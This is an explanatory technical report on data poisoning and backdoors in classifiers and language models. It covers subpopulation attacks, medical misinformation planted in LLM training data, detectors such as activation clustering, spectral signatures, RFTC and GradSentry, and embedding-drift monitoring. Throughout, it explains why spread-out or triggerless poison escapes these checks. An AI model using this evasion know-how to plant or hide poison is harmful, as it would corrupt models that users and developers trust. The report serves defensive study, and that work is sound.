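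### A limit on automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms cannot resist the attack. The theorem covers algorithms whose label for a group depends only on the training labels within that group. For any training set of n examples drawn from k such groups, some attack of at most n/k examples changes the resulting classifier more than half the time.

The proof uses the smallest of the k groups, which contains at most n/k of the n examples. If the attacker adds a copy of each example in that group with the opposite label, the group has as many false labels as true ones, and the learner cannot tell which are which. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, 100 false labels are enough. More diverse data contains more groups, so an attacker needs a smaller share of poison.

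The result assumes that the learner decides group by group. Some simple methods do this, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training examples. Earlier theoretical work suggests that neural networks do too, but the experiments only partly fit this assumption. Even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one, no group fell to 0% accuracy, and many groups were hard to damage. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues extended the theorem from the smallest group to any group, for an attacker who can flip existing labels. They expect learners that only roughly follow the assumption to have a similar weakness.

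Existing defences gave mixed results. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains the model and drops the examples with the highest error. On one UTKFace group it reduced the target damage from 48 points to about zero, but on another the damage rose from 24 points to 26. If the model has already learned to fit the poisoned examples in a group, the genuine examples have high error, and TRIM drops them instead. Two defences that look for poisoned examples in the model's representations did little to reduce the damage.

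The theorem applies only to defences that use no human judgement. Jagielski and colleagues therefore suggest a validation set of diverse test items whose labels people have carefully checked. They add that building one takes careful work and requires knowing which groups an attacker might target.

Careful annotation matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose a team saves effort by drawing its test items, labels included, from the incoming data it trains on. In a two-label task where half of a group's labels are false, a model that is right on a fraction a of the group scores ½a + ½(1 − a) = ½, whatever a is. The clean model and the badly damaged one both score 50%, so the comparison shows no drop.

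### Which groups are easiest to damage

If researchers could predict which groups are vulnerable, a team would know where to spend its annotation budget. Two studies have looked for predictors, but their results conflict on the most obvious one, group size.

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets: census records, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and photographs of celebrities. They flipped the labels of up to two thirds of a group in the first two datasets and up to four fifths in the third. They then compared different-sized models from the same family. With two poisoned labels for each clean one, the largest models suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean labels, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

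They found that the attacks did little damage to the smallest groups, averaging 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs even at high doses. Attacks on the largest groups harmed every model, and model size made almost no difference. Size mattered most for the mid-sized groups of comments. For example, the training set of about 269,000 comments included 314 non-toxic ones about Buddhists. After the same attack, the smallest model lost 2 points on this group and a larger one lost 82. These models were small versions of BERT, so extending the trend to current language models is risky, particularly as the two pretraining studies from 2026 disagree on whether poison persists more in larger models.

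Rose, Suya and Evans found no such link with group size in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, on 12,317 groups in synthetic data and 2,736 in the census data. They measured how hard a group was to poison by the smallest amount of poison, relative to the whole training set, that made the model misclassify half of the group. The clean model's accuracy on a group did not predict this difficulty either.

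The two results may be compatible. Gupta and colleagues set the dose in proportion to group size, so a group of 314 received about 200 false labels and a group of 5,541 received about 3,700. The larger groups may have been harmed more simply because they contained more false labels.

One predictor of how hard a group was to attack in Rose and colleagues' experiments was how much a model's loss on the clean data had to rise for it to get at least half of the group wrong. To estimate this, they looked for the model that best fitted the clean data while making those errors, and compared its loss with the ordinary model's. Groups that required only a small increase were easy to attack. Such a group lies apart from the rest of the data, so the decision boundary can move across it without disturbing other points. A group surrounded by similar examples with correct labels is harder to attack because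 those examples pull the boundary back. In one dataset with well-separated classes, the poison needed ranged from just over 5% of the training set for the easiest of four groups to just under 36% for the hardest.

The groups that are easiest to damage are also those whose damage spreads least to other inputs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the aggregate score. A team also can't easily identify these groups from their descriptions. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "unmarried" required poison equal to 2% of the training set, while attacking those listed as "not in family" required 7%, even though the two groups were similar in size and the clean model classified both perfectly. A team could compute the loss difference for each of its slices, but that means training at least one extra model per slice, which takes little compute for a linear classifier but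 too much to be practical for a large language model.

### Medical misinformation in language models

The best-known test of narrow damage to a language model comes from Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attacker who plants medical falsehoods in text that developers collect from the web. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 false articles, about 1,500 pages in all, which the team generated for $5.

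The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, reports that the team measured this with adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers, and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The standard benchmarks alone would therefore have missed the damage.

The benchmarks may have missed the change for at least two reasons. Few of their questions are probably about vaccines, so the damage would be diluted, as in any broad slice. Many benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and a model that generates falsehoods in free text may still pick the right answer from four options. In that case, even a slice containing only vaccine questions would look normal.

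The change was also small enough that a handful of spot checks on vaccines would probably have missed it. If 4.8% means percentage points, a paired comparison would need about 480 prompts to detect it reliably, assuming as before that 14% of results change between versions. If it means a relative increase from a low starting rate, the comparison would need far more.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can have a similar effect. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from October 2025, compared copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned medical examples. The study describes their scores on three medical question sets (MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA) as similar, but one of the PubMedQA scores fell from 67.7 to 61.2. On a test of 500 questions, a gap of that size would have a p-value of about 0.03 if the two scores were treated as separate samples,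 which would not survive a correction for three question sets. The drop might be chance, or it might be a real loss that the comparison was too weak to confirm. Comparing the models' answers question by question and testing them on a second set of questions could settle it.

### What slices cannot show

A backdoor does not show up in any slice if none of the test items contain its trigger. Natural test items measure only what Jagielski and colleagues call collateral damage, the attack's effect on inputs it does not target.

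The exception is a trigger that occurs in ordinary text. The name Michael activated Clarke and colleagues' backdoor, so an invariance test that swaps first names would catch it if Michael were on the test's list. The test would not catch a trigger that is a rare string of characters, because nobody would think to include it.

A group without its own slice can lose most of its accuracy while the score of the broader slice containing it barely changes. For example, if a team scored the 314 comments about Buddhists together with the 24,292 non-toxic comments about Christians, the Buddhist comments would make up 1.3% of the slice. An 82-point drop in accuracy on those comments would lower the slice's score by about 1 point.

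Clustering can find groups that have no name, but their boundaries are loose. One of the UTKFace clusters consisted mainly of older white men. Another held mostly men with beards or darker skin, and perhaps some white men in dim light. A person asked to write slices for a face classifier would be unlikely to think of that second group. But when Jagielski and colleagues used 400 clusters instead of 100, some clusters had no items in the test set, so no test score could reveal damage to them.

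*A change of tone or opinion* goes unnoticed if no benchmark item scores it. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one of two companies. A model with that bias could answer factual questions about both companies correctly while recommending the favoured one more often. A tutoring model could become dismissive towards beginners and score just as well in mathematics. Slicing such a benchmark more finely would not help, because it grades only whether the answers are correct.

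### What targeted test items can recover

Targeted items are most useful when a team can guess the subject of an attack but not its details. Some evidence comes from *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), in which Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted medical falsehoods by altering a model's weights. They did not alter its training data, so this was not a poisoning attack in the sense used here. Prompts about the planted falsehood revealed the change. But a defender would have to think to ask about that particular fact, which is much easier for a drug's maximum dose than for an obscure interaction between two drugs.

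Alber and colleagues checked their models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. This screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and roughly four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. It needs no clean copy of the model or list of suspected falsehoods, so it can catch falsehoods the team did not anticipate. However, it works only in fields where the accepted facts have already been written down, so it would be little use for opinions, style or recent news. It also catches errors of any origin, so a flagged passage is not by itself a sign of poisoning. To look for poisoning, the team would compare the rate of flagged passages before and after the update.

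*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main safety signal. It recommends that developers and health systems test for adversarial misinformation, check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases and monitor how often the model makes things up.

Detecting a change in a model's opinions requires test items written for that purpose. To look for a commercial bias, a team could ask the old and new versions for several hundred product recommendations, with the competitors' names in random order, and count how often each version picks each company. The counts show whether the update changed the model's preference, even though no answer is right or wrong. The same approach works for politeness, length or willingness to refuse, as long as the team decides in advance what to count.

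A team cannot write such items for every possible group. In the census data, combinations of up to three attributes gave Rose and colleagues 4,338 groups. Testing all of them would lower the corrected threshold for flagging any single group to about 0.00001. To pass it, a group would have to lose at least 18 items and gain none. It makes more sense to start with the groups and topics where wrong answers would do the most harm or where an outsider has something to gain, and to give each enough items to show a moderate drop. To find groups that nobody would think of, the team has to start from the data and look for examples that cluster together.

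## Finding poisoned examples as clusters in the training data

Poisoned examples made for one purpose usually have something in common. A method that finds it needs no test items for the targeted group and no knowledge of the trigger. The best-known methods of this kind date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers. Attempts to adapt them to models that write free text have only partly succeeded.

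### Why poisoned examples group together

Suppose an attacker takes positive film reviews, adds a trigger phrase and labels them negative. Most of the words in these reviews suggest a positive label, so the phrase is the only reliable clue to the negative one. Training gives the phrase a large weight, and the poisoned reviews then share a strong feature in the model's internal representations that genuine negative reviews lack.

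Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe this as a difference in how the network reaches its answer. It labels a genuine negative review by responding to features of negative reviews, but it labels a poisoned one by responding to features of positive reviews together with the trigger. The activity inside the network therefore differs even though the label is the same. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that training pushes a classifier to amplify the trigger's signal because the trigger alone predicts the label so well.

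Without that amplification, the poison is much harder to see. Chen and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering by raw pixels sorted only 58.6% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, while clustering by the trained model's representations sorted 99.97% correctly. Tran and colleagues also found the signal in raw images too weak to detect. A team therefore has to train a model on the suspect data before it can examine the data this way. An off-the-shelf encoder has never learned the link between the trigger and the label, so it may place the poisoned examples among the clean ones.

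### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues needs no trusted clean data. It has six steps:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record its activations in the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a label.
3. Sort the examples by class and treat each class separately.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
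5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is the hardest, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains any poison. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to judge whether the split indicates poisoning.

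The method that takes the least computation is to compare the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually very close to 15/85. Clean classes tended to split more evenly, although two of them split 30/70. Size is therefore a poor guide when the poisoned share is near a third, and probably also when it is tiny, since k-means tends to cut a large cloud of points in half rather than isolate a few at its edge.

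The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each example it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the other cluster. An average near 1 means two distinct clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. Across ten test classes, the scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm, but only someone who had already seen the results could have chosen it. One class, of warning signs, scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

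The most reliable test also required the most computation. Chen and colleagues remove one cluster, train a new model on the remaining data, and use it to classify the removed examples. The new model should mostly agree with the labels of a clean cluster, but should assign most examples in a poisoned cluster to the class they originally came from. They divide the number of examples that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13, and clean ones at least 3.5.

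In the original experiments, activation clustering identified all the poisoned examples among traffic signs and film reviews without flagging a clean one, and nearly all of them among the digits. However, the datasets were small and contained a lot of poison, with at least 10% of the targeted class poisoned in every test. On the traffic signs, the backdoor did not work when 10% or less of the class was poisoned.

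A person can also check a suspicious cluster by reading a summary of it. The film reviews labelled negative split into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The most typical words in the larger cluster included "bad" and "dull", while those in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the made-up signature that served as the trigger. A person comparing the two lists would have seen that something was wrong with the smaller cluster.

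### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work class by class, but they give every example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let R(xᵢ) be the model's representation of example i in a class of n examples. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the average representation, R̂ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ), and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
2. Find the direction v along which these centred representations vary most. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
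3. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the team thinks the class could contain.

Suppose a class has ten examples and each representation is two numbers. Eight clean examples form a square around the point (1, 1), and two poisoned examples lie at (5, 7) and (7, 5). The average of all ten is (2, 2). The centred points vary most along the diagonal, so v = (1, 1)/√2, and the score of a point (x, y) is (x + y − 4)²/2.

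| Examples | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) and (7, 5) | poisoned | 32 |
| (0, 0) | clean | 8 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | clean | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | clean | 2 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | clean | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | clean | 0 |

If the team allows for two poisoned examples, it removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned examples and the clean one at (0, 0). The clean example is the furthest from the poison, but it also scores highly because the score squares the distance and is therefore high at both ends of the line. The method would also remove three examples from a class with no poison in it, because some examples always have the highest scores. It can therefore help clean data that the team already distrusts, but its output alone can't show whether the data is poisoned.

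Tran and colleagues proved that clean and poisoned examples are separable along v if their average representations are far enough apart. The condition is

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If it holds, some cut-off along v has less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones short of it. The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer. It is about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. The method can still work at shorter distances, as Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants, but the guarantee is of little use against rare poison. An attacker may not need much more than that: in tests on models of source code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025)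 reports a 100% success rate for every attack it tried, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

The original experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Adding poisoned plane images to the bird class raised the top singular value, which measures the variation along v, by 35%. For cars in the cat class, it rose by 85%. The method removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main settings. In the worst setting it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor there was also the weakest, with a success rate of 74.2% before the removal. Retraining reduced that rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

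Both teams tested whether a class with natural subgroups would hide the poison. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Their methods still found all or nearly all of the poison. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model does not need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, but must still separate poisoned examples from the class they came from. Subtle triggers are a bigger problem. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

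### Fine-tuning data without classes

Both methods begin by sorting examples into classes, but the data for fine-tuning a language model usually has none. If the team treats the whole dataset as a single class, the clusters will probably mostly reflect differences in content, such as those between recipes and computer code. The team also has to decide which part of each example to represent, because an example consists of a prompt and a response that may be many words long. Poisoned examples may share a piece of text in their responses instead of a label.

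Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for this shared text with a method called RFTC. They first compare each response with the answer of a small reference model, which they assume the same attacker has not compromised. For each sentence in the response, they measure how many of its two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer, and they flag the example as suspicious if any sentence has too few. They filter first because clustering a whole dataset takes a lot of memory, and because poison that makes up 1% of the data makes up a much larger share of the suspicious examples.

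RFTC then represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the set, and groups the responses with k-means. Poisoned responses contain the same malicious text and so lie close together, while clean responses are more varied. RFTC keeps the most varied cluster as clean and discards the others. Whenever it finds more than one cluster, it therefore discards some examples, even if none is poisoned.

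Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clusters altogether. They argue that clustering can fail when poison is so rare that it forms no cluster, and also when it is so common that the clean examples are the smaller group. Their method scores each example by its gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. They take the gradient of the model's final layer, which is a large matrix, and compute its 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆. These measure how much of the change lies in each of its main directions. With pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, the score is

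H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

The score is 0 when the whole change lies in one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. Their explanation is that the model has to learn from a poisoned example both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. If the scores form two peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between them; otherwise it is 0.7.

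The table compares these methods with several others. GraCeFul groups examples by their gradients and flags the smaller group, while CUBE clusters the representations of a trained model. ONION looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more predictable, and the BERTScore method measures how much a backdoored model's output changes when someone rewrites the input. Both sets of tests used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

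| Test | Method | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation, 10,000 examples | RFTC | 98–100% | 0.0% |
| Same | GraCeFul | 34–100% | 2–4% |
| Same | BERTScore | 7–63% | 24–54% |
| Full translation sets, rare-word triggers only | ONION | 100% | 77–85% |
| WebQA questions, 10% poisoned | GradSentry | 100% | about 8–10% |
| Same | GraCeFul | 89–90% | about 0% |
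| Same | CUBE | 100% | about 20–23% |

The translation results come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues and the WebQA results from Zhao and colleagues. The WebQA false alarm figures follow from the published detection rates and F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

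The new methods did well in their developers' own tests, but GraCeFul's results varied widely between datasets. On one translation dataset, it found 83.8% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor still worked 61.6% of the time, so removing most of the poison may not be enough. On WebQA, it missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor never worked.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and a method flags all of them along with 4% of the clean ones. That 4% is 396 examples, so about four out of five flagged examples are clean. Losing them is probably acceptable if a team only wants to filter its data. But the flags are much less useful for determining whether anyone has tampered with the data, because the method would also flag about 400 examples in a completely clean dataset.

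The poison in these tests was also fairly easy to find, because the poisoned responses in each attack contained a fixed malicious text. Less repetitive poison can be much harder to detect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poisoned examples.

Detection is easier once the team has seen the bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that activates the backdoor and ranks the training examples by how much they contributed to the response. When 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, this method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while older gradient-based methods did poorly. A team that is still wondering whether its data is poisoned can't use the method, because it has no prompt known to activate a backdoor.

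### Poison that leaves no separate cluster

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested the 2018 methods on poison without a trigger. Improta fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, to write Python code from English descriptions. The training set had 1,200 examples, of which between 0% and 20% were poisoned. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary description with code that matched it but contained a security flaw.

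Spectral signatures did best on CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning, with an F1 score of 0.34. Half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it missed three quarters of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score was 0.17 on AST-T5 and 0.02 on CodeBERT. Activation clustering reached 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5 in the best of four variants, but it often scored close to zero on CodeBERT. None of these scores is much better than the 0.33 that flagging every example would get at 20% poisoning, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.

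Both methods also raised false alarms on data with no poison. Spectral signatures flagged 10% of the clean examples, and activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61%, depending on the model and the variant.

Improta suggests that the poisoned examples left no distinct pattern in the models because they shared no trigger. The choice of representation may also have contributed. For spectral signatures, Improta used the output of the model's encoder, the part that reads the description. Since the flaw was in the code and the description looked normal, the encoder's output for poisoned examples was unlikely to differ much from that of clean examples.

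Static analysis, which searches the code for known insecure patterns, worked better than either method. Its F1 score was 0.70 at 20% poisoning, but only 0.40 at 5%, where it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. On clean data it flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples. Because it looks for insecure code directly, it doesn't depend on the poisoned examples resembling one another. The study was small, and the two stronger models had only about 220 million parameters each, so the exact scores may not hold for larger models.

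Subpopulation attacks also have no trigger, since the poisoned examples are ordinary members of a group that have been given the wrong label. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* tested both methods on the worst-hit group in a face dataset and in a film review dataset. The table gives target damage in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
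|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UTKFace) | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Deleting 15% of the data at random would remove 15% of the poison on average. On the film reviews, spectral signatures did slightly worse than random deletion, and activation clustering did only about 1.4 times as well. Both methods did better on the faces. Activation clustering found all the poison there but reduced the damage to the group by only 3.4 points, because it also removed so many genuine examples that the model got worse, and the error rate outside the group rose by 3.8 points. The damage to the group was greater after spectral signatures than before.

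Some poisoned data has also survived content filters, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reported.

### Backdoors and natural features

A method can find a clear cluster that no attacker created. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data, it is impossible to distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs there naturally.

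One of their examples uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added hats to some of the cat pictures and kept the labels, which were still correct. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify a photograph of something else as a cat if it contained a hat. The hat worked as a trigger, but an untampered dataset could also contain a few cats in hats. If an attack and an accident can produce the same dataset, nobody can tell from the dataset alone which one happened.

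Their second example comes from the unmodified ImageNet data, where the tennis ball is such a strong clue to its class that adding one to another picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. A detector that flags every feature with this kind of influence would flag tennis balls and antlers too.

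Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence rests on some assumption, even if its developers do not state it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that the poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. Each defence can fail when its assumption is false, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who anticipates the separability assumption may be able to make it false.

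They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when exactly k of the training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A few more pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while a few more pictures with grass in them change very little. To illustrate this measure of strength, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Training that many models would take far too much computation for routine use, so their detector uses a more efficient approximation.

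The case for assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data is that this ties detection to the success of the attack. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the backdoor first. This is reasonable for a team that wants a model nobody can manipulate, since a natural trigger can do as much harm as a planted one. It is less helpful to a team that wants to know whether someone has tampered with its data, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

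Experiments on natural triggers support the argument. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of images with and without natural triggers. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

The same ambiguity can arise in fine-tuning data. Suppose 400 examples form a tight cluster because their responses all end with the same odd phrase. An attacker could have written them, but so could a contractor using a template, and the text alone may not be enough to tell which.

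## Tracking how embedding clusters move over time

A cluster of 400 examples that all end with the same odd phrase is more worrying if it appeared last week than if every batch for a year has contained a similar one. To tell these cases apart, a team has to compare new embeddings with a baseline.

Embeddings can move because the data changed or because the model did, so the team should vary only one at a time. It can look for changes in the data by embedding old and new documents with the same encoder, and for changes in the model by running the same inputs through both versions. If a team instead embeds September's customer messages with September's model and October's messages with October's model, and the clusters move, it can't tell whether customers are asking about different things or the update changed how the model represents the same questions.

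### Comparing the sizes of fixed clusters

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, look for changes in data with a fixed encoder and a fixed set of clusters. Their method has four steps:

1. Embed a baseline set of documents.
2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with k-means and save the centre of each cluster.
3. Embed the new documents with the same encoder and assign each one to the nearest saved centre.
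4. Compare each cluster's share of the new documents with its share of the baseline.

The team does not run k-means again on the new documents, so each cluster covers the same region of the embedding space every month.

Two common formulas turn the shares into a single number. Let pᵢ be the baseline share of cluster i and qᵢ its new share. The population stability index is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

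A cluster adds to the index whether it grows or shrinks. Teams customarily set the alert level somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which compares both sets of shares with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no cluster in common. Unlike the PSI, it is still defined when a cluster is empty in one of the sets.

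Suppose questions about billing, logins and refunds make up 50%, 30% and 20% of messages one month, and 40%, 30% and 30% the next. The PSI is 0.063 and the JSD is 0.011. A tenth of all messages have shifted from billing to refunds, but the PSI is still below the usual alert level.

### An extra 250 documents in a million

Poisoning can involve far smaller changes. Suppose a batch has one million documents, and a cluster that normally holds 500 of them receives 250 more, the number of poisoned documents that was enough in the 2025 pretraining study. The cluster's share rises from 0.0005 to 0.00075, so its term in the PSI is

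(0.00075 − 0.0005) × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.0001.

That is about a thousandth of 0.1, the lowest usual alert level. To raise the PSI to 0.1 on its own, this cluster would have to grow from 500 documents to about 26,000.

Lowering the alert level would not help, because the index adds up small random differences from every cluster. If the million documents fall into 2,000 clusters of about 500 each, these differences alone produce a PSI of about 0.004 between two clean batches of this size, which is 40 times the poisoned cluster's term.

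The number of documents in the affected cluster is a much clearer signal. If documents arrive independently, this count should follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 500, the standard deviation is 22.4, so 250 extra documents would put the count about 11 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a correction for testing 2,000 clusters, about 95 extra documents would trigger an alarm.

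This calculation assumes that the team knows the normal count well. If the 500 comes from a single earlier batch, it is uncertain too, and the increase is only about 8 standard deviations. Real counts also tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution would, so a team should set its threshold from the variation in past batches.

The number of clusters matters just as much. With 10 clusters of 100,000 documents each, the standard deviation is 316, so 250 extra documents put a cluster only 0.8 standard deviations above its expected count. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues recommend using as many clusters as possible while keeping enough documents in each for a reliable comparison. In their experiments, however, going beyond 6 to 10 clusters hardly improved sensitivity. Ten clusters may be enough to detect the large changes in topic mix they tested, but far too few to detect 250 extra documents.

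If the 250 documents are spread over 250 different clusters, neither measure will detect them. Each cluster gains one document, which is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, and together the 250 documents add about 0.0000005 to the PSI. This could easily happen if the encoder groups texts by subject and the poisoned documents share a trigger but cover many subjects. The method can also miss poison that leaves the number of documents unchanged. If someone replaces the answers to existing prompts, the prompts' embeddings don't change, so the team should embed the answers as well.

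### Measuring distances between sets of embeddings

Other measures of drift don't use clusters. The simplest is *centroid distance*, the distance between the average embedding of the old documents and that of the new ones. It is quick to compute, but it can miss drift because the embeddings can move without changing their average.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the baseline documents are at −1 and half at +1. Half the new documents are at −3 and half at +3. Both averages are 0, so the centroid distance is 0. The cluster shares don't change either, because each new document is still nearest to the saved centre on its own side. Neither measure would detect that every document has moved.

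*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) would notice. It compares how similar documents are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. For old documents x and new documents y,

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y),

where κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ) is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points, and σ sets what counts as near. In the example, with σ = 4, the three averages are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so MMD² is about 0.80. For identical distributions it would be 0. To work out whether a value could be due to chance, the team shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones.

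A *domain classifier* is a model that a team trains to distinguish old documents from new ones. If it succeeds on documents it has not seen, the two sets differ. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random new document as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a share ε of the new documents is poisoned, and the classifier recognises all of them but can't distinguish the other new documents from old ones, then

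AUC = 0.5 + ε/2.

If 250 of a million new documents are poisoned, the AUC is 0.500125. It would reach an alert level of 0.55 only if 10% of the new documents were poisoned. A person might still find poisoned documents by reading the ones that the classifier ranks highest.

### Tests of drift measures

The best-known comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), predates the current generation of language models. It tested the methods on sets of small images altered by adding noise, rotating images, or removing some or all examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. The best method ran the images through a classifier trained on the baseline data, then tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately for a change, with a correction for the number of tests. The table shows how often this method detected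 a shift at the 5% significance level.

| Share of images affected | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even with 10,000 images, the method missed a third of the shifts that affected 10% of the data. The best version of MMD detected 44% of these shifts with 1,000 images, the most the team tested it on. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit shifts of this size better. They do not offer their approach as a defence against deliberate attacks, because an attacker could change the data without changing its reduced representation.

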